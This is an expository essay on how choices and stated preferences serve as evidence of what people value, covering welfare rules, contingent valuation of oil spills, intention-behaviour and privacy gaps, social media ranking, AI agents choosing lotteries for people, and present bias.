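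The guest also knowingly went without something she wanted. If she did it out of decency and gained nothing by it, her choice is a small case of what Sen calls commitment, like the famine donor's yearly gift. Sen proposed in *Rational Fools* that economists add metarankings, which are rankings of rankings, to represent such people. The guest ranks the apple above nothing by her own advantage, but below nothing by good manners. Her metaranking puts the manners ranking above the advantage ranking for deciding at dinner. Hausman would combine all these considerations into one total ranking. On either view, her choice not to take the apple is no evidence that she dislikes apples.

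### Frames and defaults

People's choices vary with things they care about, such as meetings and manners, but also with things that hardly anyone would claim to care about. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the one on top without considering what is in either. An observer might well conclude that he prefers that candidate.

Such features, known as frames, include the order of the options, a number somebody has just mentioned, and the default, which is what a person gets by doing nothing. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest distinguishing a frame from a feature of the option itself by imagining that someone else makes the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if a friend picks it. But if the red car was the person's default, that is a fact about her choosing, and it no longer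 applies once the friend takes over. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will differ on which features count as frames.

Their rule ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. Suppose an employer lets staff pay 3%, 6% or 15% of their salary into a pension. It sometimes enrols people at the lowest rate on offer and sometimes at the highest, and they are free to switch. One employee would choose as follows.

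| Rates on offer | Her choice if the lowest is the default | Her choice if the highest is the default |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 6% | 3% | 6% |
| 3% and 15% | 3% | 3% |
| 6% and 15% | 6% | 6% |
| All three | 3% | 6% |

She never chooses 15% when she could have a lower rate, so 3% and 6% both rank above it. But when 3% and 6% are both available, she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, so the rule doesn't rank those two.

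This doesn't mean that she is indifferent between them. If she were, a $10 bonus for choosing 3% would lead her to choose it under either default, but she might still stay at 6% when that was the default. Her choices under each default, taken alone, fit a utility function. Bernheim and Rangel prove that in such a case their rule ranks one option above another exactly when the utility functions for all the frames do.

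They also prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, provided we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, but picks tea when all three are available. The rule ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice. It leaves tea and juice unranked, because the person sometimes chooses each when the other is available. The condition is hard to meet, because no employer will see one person make all eight choices in the table. Most of them would have to be predicted from a model of how she behaves.

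If a person picks one option over another in any frame, the rule also never ranks the rejected option above the chosen one. Any other rule with this property ranks only some of the pairs that this one does. This does not settle whether a rule ought to have the property.

### Which choices were mistakes?

Some behavioural economists would discard certain choices as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this, partly because an analyst who considers more frames will find more conflicts between choices. They admit that if the analyst included every conceivable situation, choices might become nearly useless as a guide to welfare. The analyst may therefore leave out some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate people, before applying the rule.

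The employee's ranking then depends on which of her choices the analyst discards. 6% ranks above 3% if the analyst drops the choices she made under the low default, and below it if the analyst drops those she made under the high default. The analyst can't decide which to drop from her choices alone, so Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state these judgements openly and, where possible, justify them by objective criteria.

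The most straightforward evidence of a mistake is evidence of what the person knew. Sam's surprise at the taste is good evidence that he had misidentified the paste. In the pension case, the employer could check whether the employee ever opened the enrolment form. If she didn't, her staying at 3% is very weak evidence of whether she prefers 3% to 6%. If she read the form and stayed, she may have taken the default for her employer's advice, and it would help to know whether the employer meant it as advice. Or she may have decided that switching wasn't worth half an hour of paperwork, which is a good reason to stay and not a mistake.

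Practice can also expose errors. People often ask more money to give up something than they would pay to get it, and *Preference Discovery* cites several experiments in which this gap shrank as people chose repeatedly, which suggests that some of it was error. But the same paper argues that people can settle into consistent choices that don't match their underlying preferences. Someone who always goes back to the first decent restaurant he found will seem to have a clear preference for it, but he may never learn that he would have liked the one next door better.

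An observer who controls the frame can vary it. If the person with the files still takes the top one after a reshuffle, his choice didn't depend on the candidates. Other order effects are more informative. Rubinstein and Salant discuss people who take the first option that is good enough. If the menu is reshuffled often enough, a diner who chooses this way will eventually choose every dish he finds acceptable, but he will never choose an unacceptable dish while an acceptable one is available. Bernheim and Rangel's rule works well here, since it ranks all the acceptable dishes above all the others and leaves the acceptable ones unranked among themselves.

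Their own example of a shopper buying jam is harder. She buys strawberry when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps the thirty jars overwhelmed her, in which case her first choice is better evidence of what she prefers. Evidence that she gave up after reading four labels would support that explanation. Without such evidence, the rule leaves strawberry jam and no jam unranked, which seems right. An analyst who discards her second choice merely because he thinks she would be happier with jam is assuming the preference he set out to discover.

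Bernheim and Rangel's rule also doesn't help if a person acts to minimise the satisfaction of his own preferences, which is the possibility behind Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who does this because of a fault in how he decides. If frames didn't affect him, the rule would rank all his options in the reverse of his actual order of preference. An observer would need another kind of evidence, and the obvious first step is to ask him.

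## Can people be asked what they prefer?

People care about some things that never affect their choices. A woman in Ohio may want the coast of Alaska to stay free of oil even though she will never go there. She buys nothing that depends on it, so even a complete record of her shopping would not show that she cares, and somebody would have to ask her. Economists call the value she places on the coast passive use value. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) notes that economists often say this value leaves no behavioural trace.

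In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. One study valued the lost recreation in the Sound at $4 million. A survey for the State of Alaska estimated that the American public would pay up to about $3 billion to avoid such a spill. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, compares the two figures to show how much an assessment misses if it counts only visitors. Carson worked on the survey for the state, and Exxon sponsored much of the early research that criticised this survey method.

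### A vote on a tax

The survey used contingent valuation, a method in which researchers describe a change to people, tell them what they would have to pay for it, and ask whether they would accept it. It is called contingent because the answers depend on the scenario described. The Alaska team spent 18 months developing the questionnaire. Interviewers then questioned 1,043 people across the United States, with a response rate of 75.2%. Each interview took about 40 minutes, almost half of which was spent explaining the scenario.

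The interviewer showed maps and photographs of the Sound and described the damage. The spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no species with extinction, and scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. The interviewer then described a programme to prevent a second spill, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years.

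The payment vehicle, or the way people would pay, was a one-time federal tax on households, alongside a tax on the oil companies. The team had also tested higher oil prices as the vehicle, but Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, and petrol prices were so unstable that they might have distorted the answers.

Finally, the interviewer asked whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it cost her household a specific amount, which the team had chosen at random from $10, $30, $60 and $120. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, advise against asking respondents for the most they would pay, because people rarely have to put a price on a public good and because they can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it.

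One vote shows only whether a person would pay one particular price, but the share of yes votes at each price shows how willingness to pay varies across the population. In the Alaska survey, 67% voted yes at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Everyone also answered a second question at a higher or lower price. Carson and colleagues fitted a curve to both sets of answers and estimated that median willingness to pay was about $30 per household and the mean was $97.

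The researchers multiplied the median willingness to pay by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which they described as a lower bound. The mean would have given $4.9 billion or $7.2 billion, depending on the estimation method. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages and restitution, and spent over $2 billion more on response and restoration.

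A vote against the programme did not always mean that the voter didn't care about the Sound. About 18% of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for all of it, and others doubted that the escort ships would work. Carson and colleagues calculate that the median would have been $48 if nobody had raised the first objection and everyone had accepted the scenario's account of the damage and the ships. So answers depend on beliefs as well as preferences, as Sam's spoonful of wasabi did. But an interviewer can at least ask about the beliefs.

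### The Gulf of Mexico

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, economists and survey researchers working for the US government carried out a larger survey of the same kind. In 2013 and 2014, interviewers asked 3,656 adults to vote on a one-time tax to prevent another such spill. The response rate was 48%. Some respondents heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

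| One-time tax | Voted yes, smaller set of injuries | Voted yes, larger set of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

A cautious way to calculate an average from such a table is to assume that people would pay no more than the highest price they are known to accept. In the last column, 57.7% of households would pay $15 and 48.8% would pay $65, so 8.9% are counted at $15. Another 10.8% are counted at $65, 3.4% at $135, 6.5% at $265, 28.1% at $435, and the rest at zero. The average is about $152. The team calculated $153 and multiplied it by 112.6 million households to get $17.2 billion.

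Four fifths of that average comes from the people who accepted the highest tax. If the survey had stopped at $265, the same calculation would have given about $105. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't conflict, but the total depends on which prices the researchers asked about. The average also doesn't show how divided people were, since a tax of $65 would have narrowly lost the vote.

These problems are common. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) examined 120 data sets from 51 articles. On average, 23% of people still said yes at the highest price. In 22% of comparisons between two prices, a larger share said yes at the higher price. These reversals could be due to chance, because the average study asked only 71 people about each price.

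BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The parties kept their reasons confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey mattered.

### Rules for a survey that a court could use

In the early 1990s, the dispute over the Alaska survey led the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to ask a panel of experts whether contingent valuation could be reliable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates, chaired the panel. It recommended random samples, preferably face-to-face interviews, and a question framed as a vote on a tax. It also said that interviewers should remind people of similar places that the spill had not damaged, let them choose not to vote, and ask them why they voted as they did. Where two designs seemed equally good, the panel advised researchers to pick the one likely to give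 the lower estimate.

The panel also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would call a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer or didn't understand the task, or if their answers varied too little with the amount of damage. It concluded that a survey following its rules could be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages. But it did not think a survey could determine the amount precisely, and it expected people to overstate what they would pay.

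### Choosing between packages

Market researchers had long faced a similar problem with products that did not exist yet. One of their methods is conjoint analysis, in which people rate, rank or choose between products described by a list of features, and the researcher uses their answers to work out how much each feature matters. In a discrete choice experiment, a closely related method, people pick one option from a small set, usually several times, with the features and prices changing each time.

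Suppose a railway company shows travellers pairs of tickets that differ in price, journey time and whether the seat is in a quiet carriage. It fits the logit formula to their choices and finds that a quiet carriage adds 1.0 to a ticket's score, while each extra dollar subtracts 0.05. A quiet seat that costs $20 more therefore scores the same as an ordinary one, and the travellers' willingness to pay for quiet is 1.0 / 0.05, or $20.

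If both coefficients were twice as large, at 2.0 and −0.10, the travellers would choose more predictably, and 73% rather than 62% of them would take the quiet seat at an extra $10. The answer would still be $20, because the logit formula's sensitivity number, γ, multiplies both coefficients and cancels when the researcher divides one by the other. A sum of money can therefore be easier to interpret than a raw score. It still doesn't measure how strongly people feel, because people with more money will often pay more, as with the concert ticket.

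The price coefficient is the most likely to be wrong in a survey, because respondents don't actually pay anything. If they gave the price a little less weight than they would at the ticket office, for a coefficient of −0.04, the estimate would rise to $25. The price coefficient doesn't affect comparisons between features, though. A faster train with a coefficient of 0.5 is worth half as much as a quiet carriage either way. This fits the experience of market researchers, who find surveys better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand, according to Arrow and colleagues.

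### Would they really pay?

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the consequences are real. Arrow and colleagues describe several early tests for it. In Norway, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawned, and asked another group to actually give it. More people agreed when the gift was hypothetical, but the sums they named were similar to those real donors gave. A survey about strawberries overestimated how many people would buy at a given price, sometimes by as much as 50%.

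The typical gap in such experiments is moderate. Carson cites a meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues (2005), in which the median ratio of hypothetical to actual willingness to pay was 1.35. A few very large outliers pulled the mean well above that.

Carson argues that this figure is weak evidence about good valuation surveys, because experimenters often tell the hypothetical group that their answers will have no effect. In 2007, he and Theodore Groves set out the conditions under which a person does best by answering truthfully. She must care about the outcome and believe that her answer might influence it. The authorities must be able to make her pay if the programme goes ahead. And she must face a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that has no effect on later offers.

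Suppose the escort ships are worth $50 to her. She then has reason to vote yes to a $30 tax and no to a $60 tax, since each vote makes the outcome she wants more likely. If the money would come from voluntary donations instead, she has a reason to say yes at any price, because that encourages someone to launch an appeal and she can then leave the giving to others. The same reasoning predicts that people will exaggerate their interest in a new product, to get it into the shops, and play down their interest in an existing one, to keep its price low. The Norwegian and Montana tests both involved voluntary payments, so this account predicts their results.

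If a respondent's answer affects nothing, she has no reason to lie or to think hard, and the theory doesn't predict what she will say.

It is hard to make sure people believe their answers count. Before the Gulf interviews, the researchers sent every household a letter on Department of Commerce notepaper stressing the survey's importance for policy. The Alaska team didn't reveal its sponsor, and when interviewers asked people to guess, 42% named Exxon or the oil companies and 23% the government. The amount people were willing to pay didn't differ significantly between those who suspected the oil industry and the others, which is mildly reassuring. But it's hard to know what respondents thought their vote would do.

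The best evidence that people answer consequential surveys honestly comes from real ballots. In a few American cases, researchers have asked people about a measure in almost the same words as the ballot paper. Carson reports that the survey results were close to the actual votes, and that they tended to underestimate support if "don't know" counted as no. These ballots usually involved places that people use as well as places they only want to protect, so they only partly test passive use value.

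Carson also reports a 1996 comparison of survey estimates with estimates from behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey estimate averaged 0.89 times the estimate from behaviour. This result is of limited help because the studies weren't designed to test the condition that Carson and Groves set out later, and because the estimates from behaviour depend on assumptions of their own. Carson adds that published ratios cluster either around one or at very high values, and suspects that researchers on each side can pick out the results they expected.

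Researchers have also tried warning people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, a remedy known as cheap talk. Another remedy is to ask those who say yes how certain they are and count the doubtful ones as no. The Alaska survey similarly asked supporters how strongly they favoured the programme and let weak supporters change their vote.

Both remedies can lower an estimate, but neither shows how much lower it should be. Suppose 50% of people accept a $30 tax, 38% accept it and are at least fairly sure, and 25% accept it and are certain. Without a real vote for comparison, a researcher has no good way to choose among these figures. Arrow and colleagues thought that no mechanical correction was possible, and this still seems right for passive use value.

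### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Even people with no reason to lie may have no settled view to report. In a well-known study, researchers asked mall shoppers what they would pay for a plan to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. They told some shoppers that the plan would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. All three groups were willing to pay about the same amount on average. Critics concluded that people were paying for the warm glow of supporting a good cause, whatever its size.

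The questionnaire was flawed, however, because it also told people that the birds at risk were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who thought about the species as a whole could reasonably have seen little difference between these shares. According to Carson, when Michael Hanemann repeated the study in the same setting with shares of 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

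A scope test checks whether people will pay more for a larger amount of a good, usually by asking separate groups about different amounts. Carson's 1997 review found 30 studies in which they would. In two large face-to-face surveys, one about pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and one about a conservation zone in Australia, people were willing to pay almost twice as much for the larger good.

The Gulf survey also passed the scope test, but less convincingly. Support was higher for the larger set of injuries at every tax level, but average willingness to pay rose only from $136 to $153, a difference of a little under twice its standard error. The result can also depend on how respondents are recruited. *Estimating the Benefits to Florida Households from Avoiding Another Gulf Oil Spill* compared a random sample with an online panel that people had chosen to join, and only the random sample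 passed.

Passing a scope test shows only that people will pay detectably more for more of a good. It is harder to say how much more they should pay. Carson notes that people may care less about each additional bird, or may doubt that the government can deliver a very large project. Both are sensible reasons for a small increase. But if a small increase can always be explained this way, a scope test isn't very demanding.

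### Is no number better?

The economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Dan Hausman) wants a stricter test. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), he argues that twenty years of research have failed to solve three problems: hypothetical bias, insensitivity to scope, and the large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. He thinks respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

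Hausman's test is whether the amounts people say they would pay add up. Suppose one group says it would pay $30 to protect Prince William Sound. A second group, told that this sound is already protected, says it would pay $28 to protect another, and a third says it would pay $32 to protect both. The first two amounts should add up to the third, but they total $58, so an assessor who valued the sounds separately would get nearly twice the figure of one who valued them together. Hausman expects real surveys to fail in roughly this way, and says he would reconsider if they routinely passed.

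Carson replies that the second group has a strange task, because they must imagine having already received and paid for the first good. He also cites an experiment in which students failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza. This shows that the failure isn't limited to surveys about nature, but it doesn't help the assessor decide between $58 and $32.

Carson gives a similar answer about the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up. A meta-analysis found this gap to be about as large in markets as in surveys, and standard theory allows a wide gap for a public good that has no close substitute. Carson's argument is stronger on this point, but with a wide gap a court would still have two very different figures for the same loss.

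Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, also defend the method, but without claiming that the debate is over. They argue that contingent valuation studies tend to pass scope tests, that hypothetical bias raises useful questions about incentives, and that treating adding up as the definitive test has little support. The debate has continued since then. Whitehead (2024) admits one mistake in his criticism of a 2015 adding-up study, but says that correcting it doesn't change his conclusions. He disputes eleven other mistakes alleged by the study's authors.

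Hausman concludes that "no number" is better than a number from contingent valuation, and that such studies should carry no weight in public decisions. Carson objects that leaving passive use out of an assessment amounts to valuing it at zero. That is not quite fair to Hausman, who would have trustees estimate the cost of restoring the damaged environment. But restoration can take years, and the trustees can't decide how much extra habitat would make up for the loss in the meantime without some idea of how much people cared about what they lost.

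The surveys seem to deserve some weight, because people's votes respond to the price and, in the better studies, to the amount of damage. The dollar totals are much less reliable. To reduce reliance on them, Arrow and colleagues suggested that the government value a few standard oil spills with the help of an expert jury. Later surveys would ask only whether people would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent a standard one.

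## Why do people say one thing and choose another?

Researchers can rarely check what people say about an oil spill against what they do, but they can measure the difference between people's stated preferences and their behavior on exercise, privacy and social media.

### Intentions and actions

Psychologists have the most data on intentions, which are people's decisions to do something, such as exercising five times a week. An intention usually reflects a preference, though the two aren't quite the same. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combines results from 465 studies that measured intentions first and behaviour later. It reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the two, so intentions account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

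*The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that a correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show how much behaviour would change if intentions did. People who already exercise tend to intend to carry on, so intention and exercise would be correlated even if the intention had no effect. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore looked at 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. Intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation, and behaviour changed by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group exceeded about 75% of the comparison group in intention, but only about 64% in behaviour.

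Even that may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. According to Conner and Norman, the treatments in 15 further experiments barely changed intentions (by 0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Such treatments may work partly in other ways, such as by making people more confident.

A person who doesn't follow through may still have meant what she said. Intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, and Conner and Norman suggest that the same goal may be harder for someone with less time and fewer resources. If a cleaner with two jobs says she intends to swim every week and never does, that is weak evidence that she doesn't care about swimming.

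### Privacy for a small reward

People often say they care about privacy and then give their data away, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, studied it during the rollout of a digital wallet to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also randomised the order in which the wallet options appeared. The order affected which wallet students chose, and their choices often went against what they had said about privacy. Giving them more information about the trade-offs didn't help.

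The incentives give some support to the view that the students never cared much about privacy, since a student who gives up a friend's details for a small reward can't have valued protecting them highly at that moment. But the effect of the order makes the students' choices weaker evidence of what they value. A student who takes a wallet because it is at the top of the list reveals little about what they think of the wallets, just as the man who took the top file from the pile revealed little about what he thought of the candidates.

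In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) reports an online field experiment and attributes the apparent inconsistency to uncertainty about risk. Someone who hands over an email address rarely knows who will end up with it or what harm could follow. He might care a great deal about a leak and still accept a small reward, because he doesn't know how likely a leak is. The failure of extra information in the wallet experiment doesn't refute this, because explaining the trade-offs can leave the size of the risk just as unclear.

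### What people engage with and what they want to see

Social media companies act on revealed preferences on a large scale. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting user actions such as reposting, replying and lingering. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that this algorithm would have shown to each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

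Overall, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological feed, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, so ranking by engagement did no worse than showing the latest posts at giving people what they said they wanted. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 of a standard deviation lower than those in the chronological feed, and found them much angrier. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

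Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by that user's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This may be partly because the pool was small and the algorithm had picked half of it. Users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if there had been more of them.

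A feed also isn't purely the user's choice, since the platform decides, for its own reasons, which behaviour to count. Young American adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) attributed platforms' reliance on engagement to those reasons, rather than seeing it as a reflection of what users value.

### Do people know how they choose?

People's statements may be inaccurate because they don't know their own preferences well or can't put them into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) is a good test of this because it gave people a reason to describe their preferences carefully.

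The 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. Some pairs were easy, with one lottery plainly better. Others were hard to compare, and the rest came from a set that often leads people to violate expected utility theory. Each subject then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 more choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents.

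For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up one agent that saw the first 13 choices and another that saw only the instructions. Both agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. An agent's picks, rather than the subject's own, had a three-in-four chance of determining the bonus. The instructions therefore had real consequences, so hypothetical bias can't explain why the agent that saw only the instructions did worse.

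| What the agent knew about the subject | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent that knew nothing about the subject was right 65% of the time. The instructions raised this by six percentage points and the choices by nine. Two choices helped as much as the instructions if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that test expected utility theory. Choices from the easy pairs were less useful because most people choose the same option in them.

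The same model wrote the AI instructions after seeing a subject's 13 choices and being given the same task of describing that person's preferences. Its descriptions predicted about as well as the choices themselves. So words can describe these preferences adequately, but the subjects' own descriptions weren't very informative. Those averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for the AI's, and used "highest" and "chance" far more often, while the AI favoured "expected" and "value".

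This doesn't show that the subjects could have written equally good instructions by looking inward, because the AI was summarising choice data. The result also depends on which AI writes the instructions. When the analysis was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions reached only 71%, no better than the subjects' own.

Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Suppose a woman would take a guaranteed prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but would take a 20% chance of the larger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose the same way both times. "Take the higher average payment" is easy to write down, but few people could explain that certainty appeals to them more than it should. For subjects who never showed a pattern like hers, the two agents did about equally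 well. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent with choices by 2.6.

The subjects also had to pick which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. These mistakes might reflect ignorance about AI as much as about themselves. The choice mattered, since 46% of subjects did better with the agent that saw their choices and 28% with the one that saw their instructions.

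The main limitation is that agents were scored against people's later choices, which favours choice data. Suppose a man writes "take the higher average payment" but keeps being tempted by a big top prize. An agent that sees his choices can learn to give in to the same temptation and score a point each time, while one that follows his instructions scores nothing, though it may be choosing as he wishes he would. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future work, including those caused by present bias, a pull towards immediate rewards.

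Poor self-knowledge therefore makes the statement weaker evidence, but only by about three points here, on a test biased against the statement. It also affects people's accounts of how they choose more than their accounts of what they care about. AI developers disagree in practice about how much weight to give such accounts. When the researchers gave an agent both kinds of evidence and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

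### Comparing the wrong things

A gap can also appear when researchers measure something other than what people were talking about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how easily this happens, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

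Length had the strongest association with the ratings, though the survey had no question about it. A response one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Phrases expressing caution made practically no difference, even though people had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100. From these results alone, a reader would probably conclude that people don't know what they want from an AI, or won't admit it.

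But the text measures were crude. The one for factual and informative responses counted numbers and capitalised words, so an answer full of invented dates would score well. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried a measure based on how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response.

On the text measures, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't reward it noticeably more. The average effect was 0.08, where zero means that priorities made no difference, and it could easily have been due to chance. On the measures based on other people's perceptions, the effect was 0.93, and it vanished when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality. So people did tend to reward the qualities they said they cared about, at least as other readers saw them.

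Some of the improvement may arise simply because an average of many people's impressions is steadier than a count of capital letters, and so gives clearer results. The impressions also came only from responses that people had chosen as the best, and models that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the rest. A better test would have independent experts judge how factual or safe each response was.

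People's comments on their conversations were more informative about length. The researchers' coding rules detected requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, although the rules missed most of the less direct requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about this weight. An engineer who wants to know how long answers should be would therefore learn more by asking about length than about helpfulness.

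Measurements of people's choices can be wrong too. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. In the table below, positive numbers mean the posts fitted people's stated values, and negative numbers mean the posts went against them.

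| Posts considered | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| That they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| That they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| That they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| That the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People's values matched their reposts fairly well but had little to do with their replies, so the apparent gap between values and behaviour depends on which is taken as the revealed preference. Replies probably match poorly because people often reply to argue with a post. X's ranking code, as published in 2023, gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the algorithm may have been learning from arguments. The evidence on replies is thin, since they made up only 6.8% of engagement and the labelled engagement came from just 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal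 test.

Mismatched measures make many reported gaps between what people say and what they choose hard to interpret, because a researcher can widen or narrow the gap by changing what counts as a choice. Some researchers try to address this by building models that infer values from several kinds of engagement at once. The mismatch is not a reason to doubt either the statement or the choice as evidence of what people value.

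### When circumstances change

People may change their minds between saying what they want and choosing. Conner and Norman describe a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable over time, but at only 0.27 among people whose intentions were unstable. Much of the gap between intention and action may therefore come from changes of mind, in which case people's statements were accurate when they made them but later went out of date.

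People also want different things on different occasions. In the PRISM data, length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial. A person could truthfully say she likes short answers and still rate a long one about abortion law highly.

This makes individual tastes slow to learn. Chen and colleagues used half of each person's conversations to estimate how much that person cared about length, formatting and other features, and these estimates hardly correlated with estimates from the other half. The researchers did find evidence that people have stable tastes, especially about length, but their simulations showed that about six conversations per person were too few to estimate those tastes reliably.

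For the same reason, knowing about the individual did little to improve predictions. A general model, based on what people rewarded on average, ranked two responses correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model with no personal information raised it by 1.11.

Whether a change of context weakens the evidence depends on what changed. The rating and the earlier statement can both be right if a harder question calls for a longer answer. But if only the order of the wallets on a screen changed, the choice is weaker evidence than the statement.

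### The wish to look good

People may also say what they think will make a good impression. This would fit the privacy results, because few students would want to tell a researcher that they'd give up their friends' privacy for a small reward. None of these studies tested this explanation by letting a random half of the students answer anonymously and checking whether they claimed to care less than the others.

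The wish to look good can't easily explain some gaps, though. People gain little admiration from how they describe their taste in lotteries, yet the instructions still predicted less well than the choices. The Twitter users don't seem to have polished their answers much either. If they had been trying to seem fair-minded, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents, but the feed built from their answers contained about as many of these as before.

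Public choices are open to the same suspicion. A repost is a public endorsement, so reposts may match stated values closely partly because people want to be seen holding the right opinions. But this can't fully explain the match, because replies are also public and, of the users' own actions, they matched stated values least.

Because people want to look good, what they say or do is weaker evidence of what they value when others can see it. The statement is often the more visible evidence, especially in a face-to-face interview. But if someone answers an anonymous survey and then reposts an article to all her colleagues, a learner should be more careful with the repost.

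## What does it show when people restrict their own future choices?

The man who told his sister he would rather sleep has also installed a blocker that stops his videos at midnight. The blocker is a commitment device, an arrangement by which someone restricts or penalises their own future choices. Hypothetical bias can't explain why he installed it, because it really will cut him off. It only takes an option away, so he presumably expects that option to cause him trouble.

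Economists explain the wish for fewer options in two main ways, and these differ in what they imply about the man.

### Present bias

Most economic models assume that people discount a reward by the same factor for every day they have to wait. Someone who discounts like this and plans to wait for a larger reward will still want to wait when the smaller one is in front of her. Present bias is an extra weight on whatever happens now. The usual way to represent it is the beta-delta model, which multiplies a reward by δ for each period of delay, and multiplies everything that isn't immediate by β as well:

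value now = u(now) + β × [δ × u(next period) + δ² × u(the period after) + …].

Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, and a woman can have either a treat worth 6 on Friday or a treat worth 10 on Saturday. On Thursday both are in the future, so she values them at 3 and 5 and plans to wait. On Friday she values the first treat at its full 6 and Saturday's still at 5, so she takes the first, even though she has learned nothing new since Thursday.

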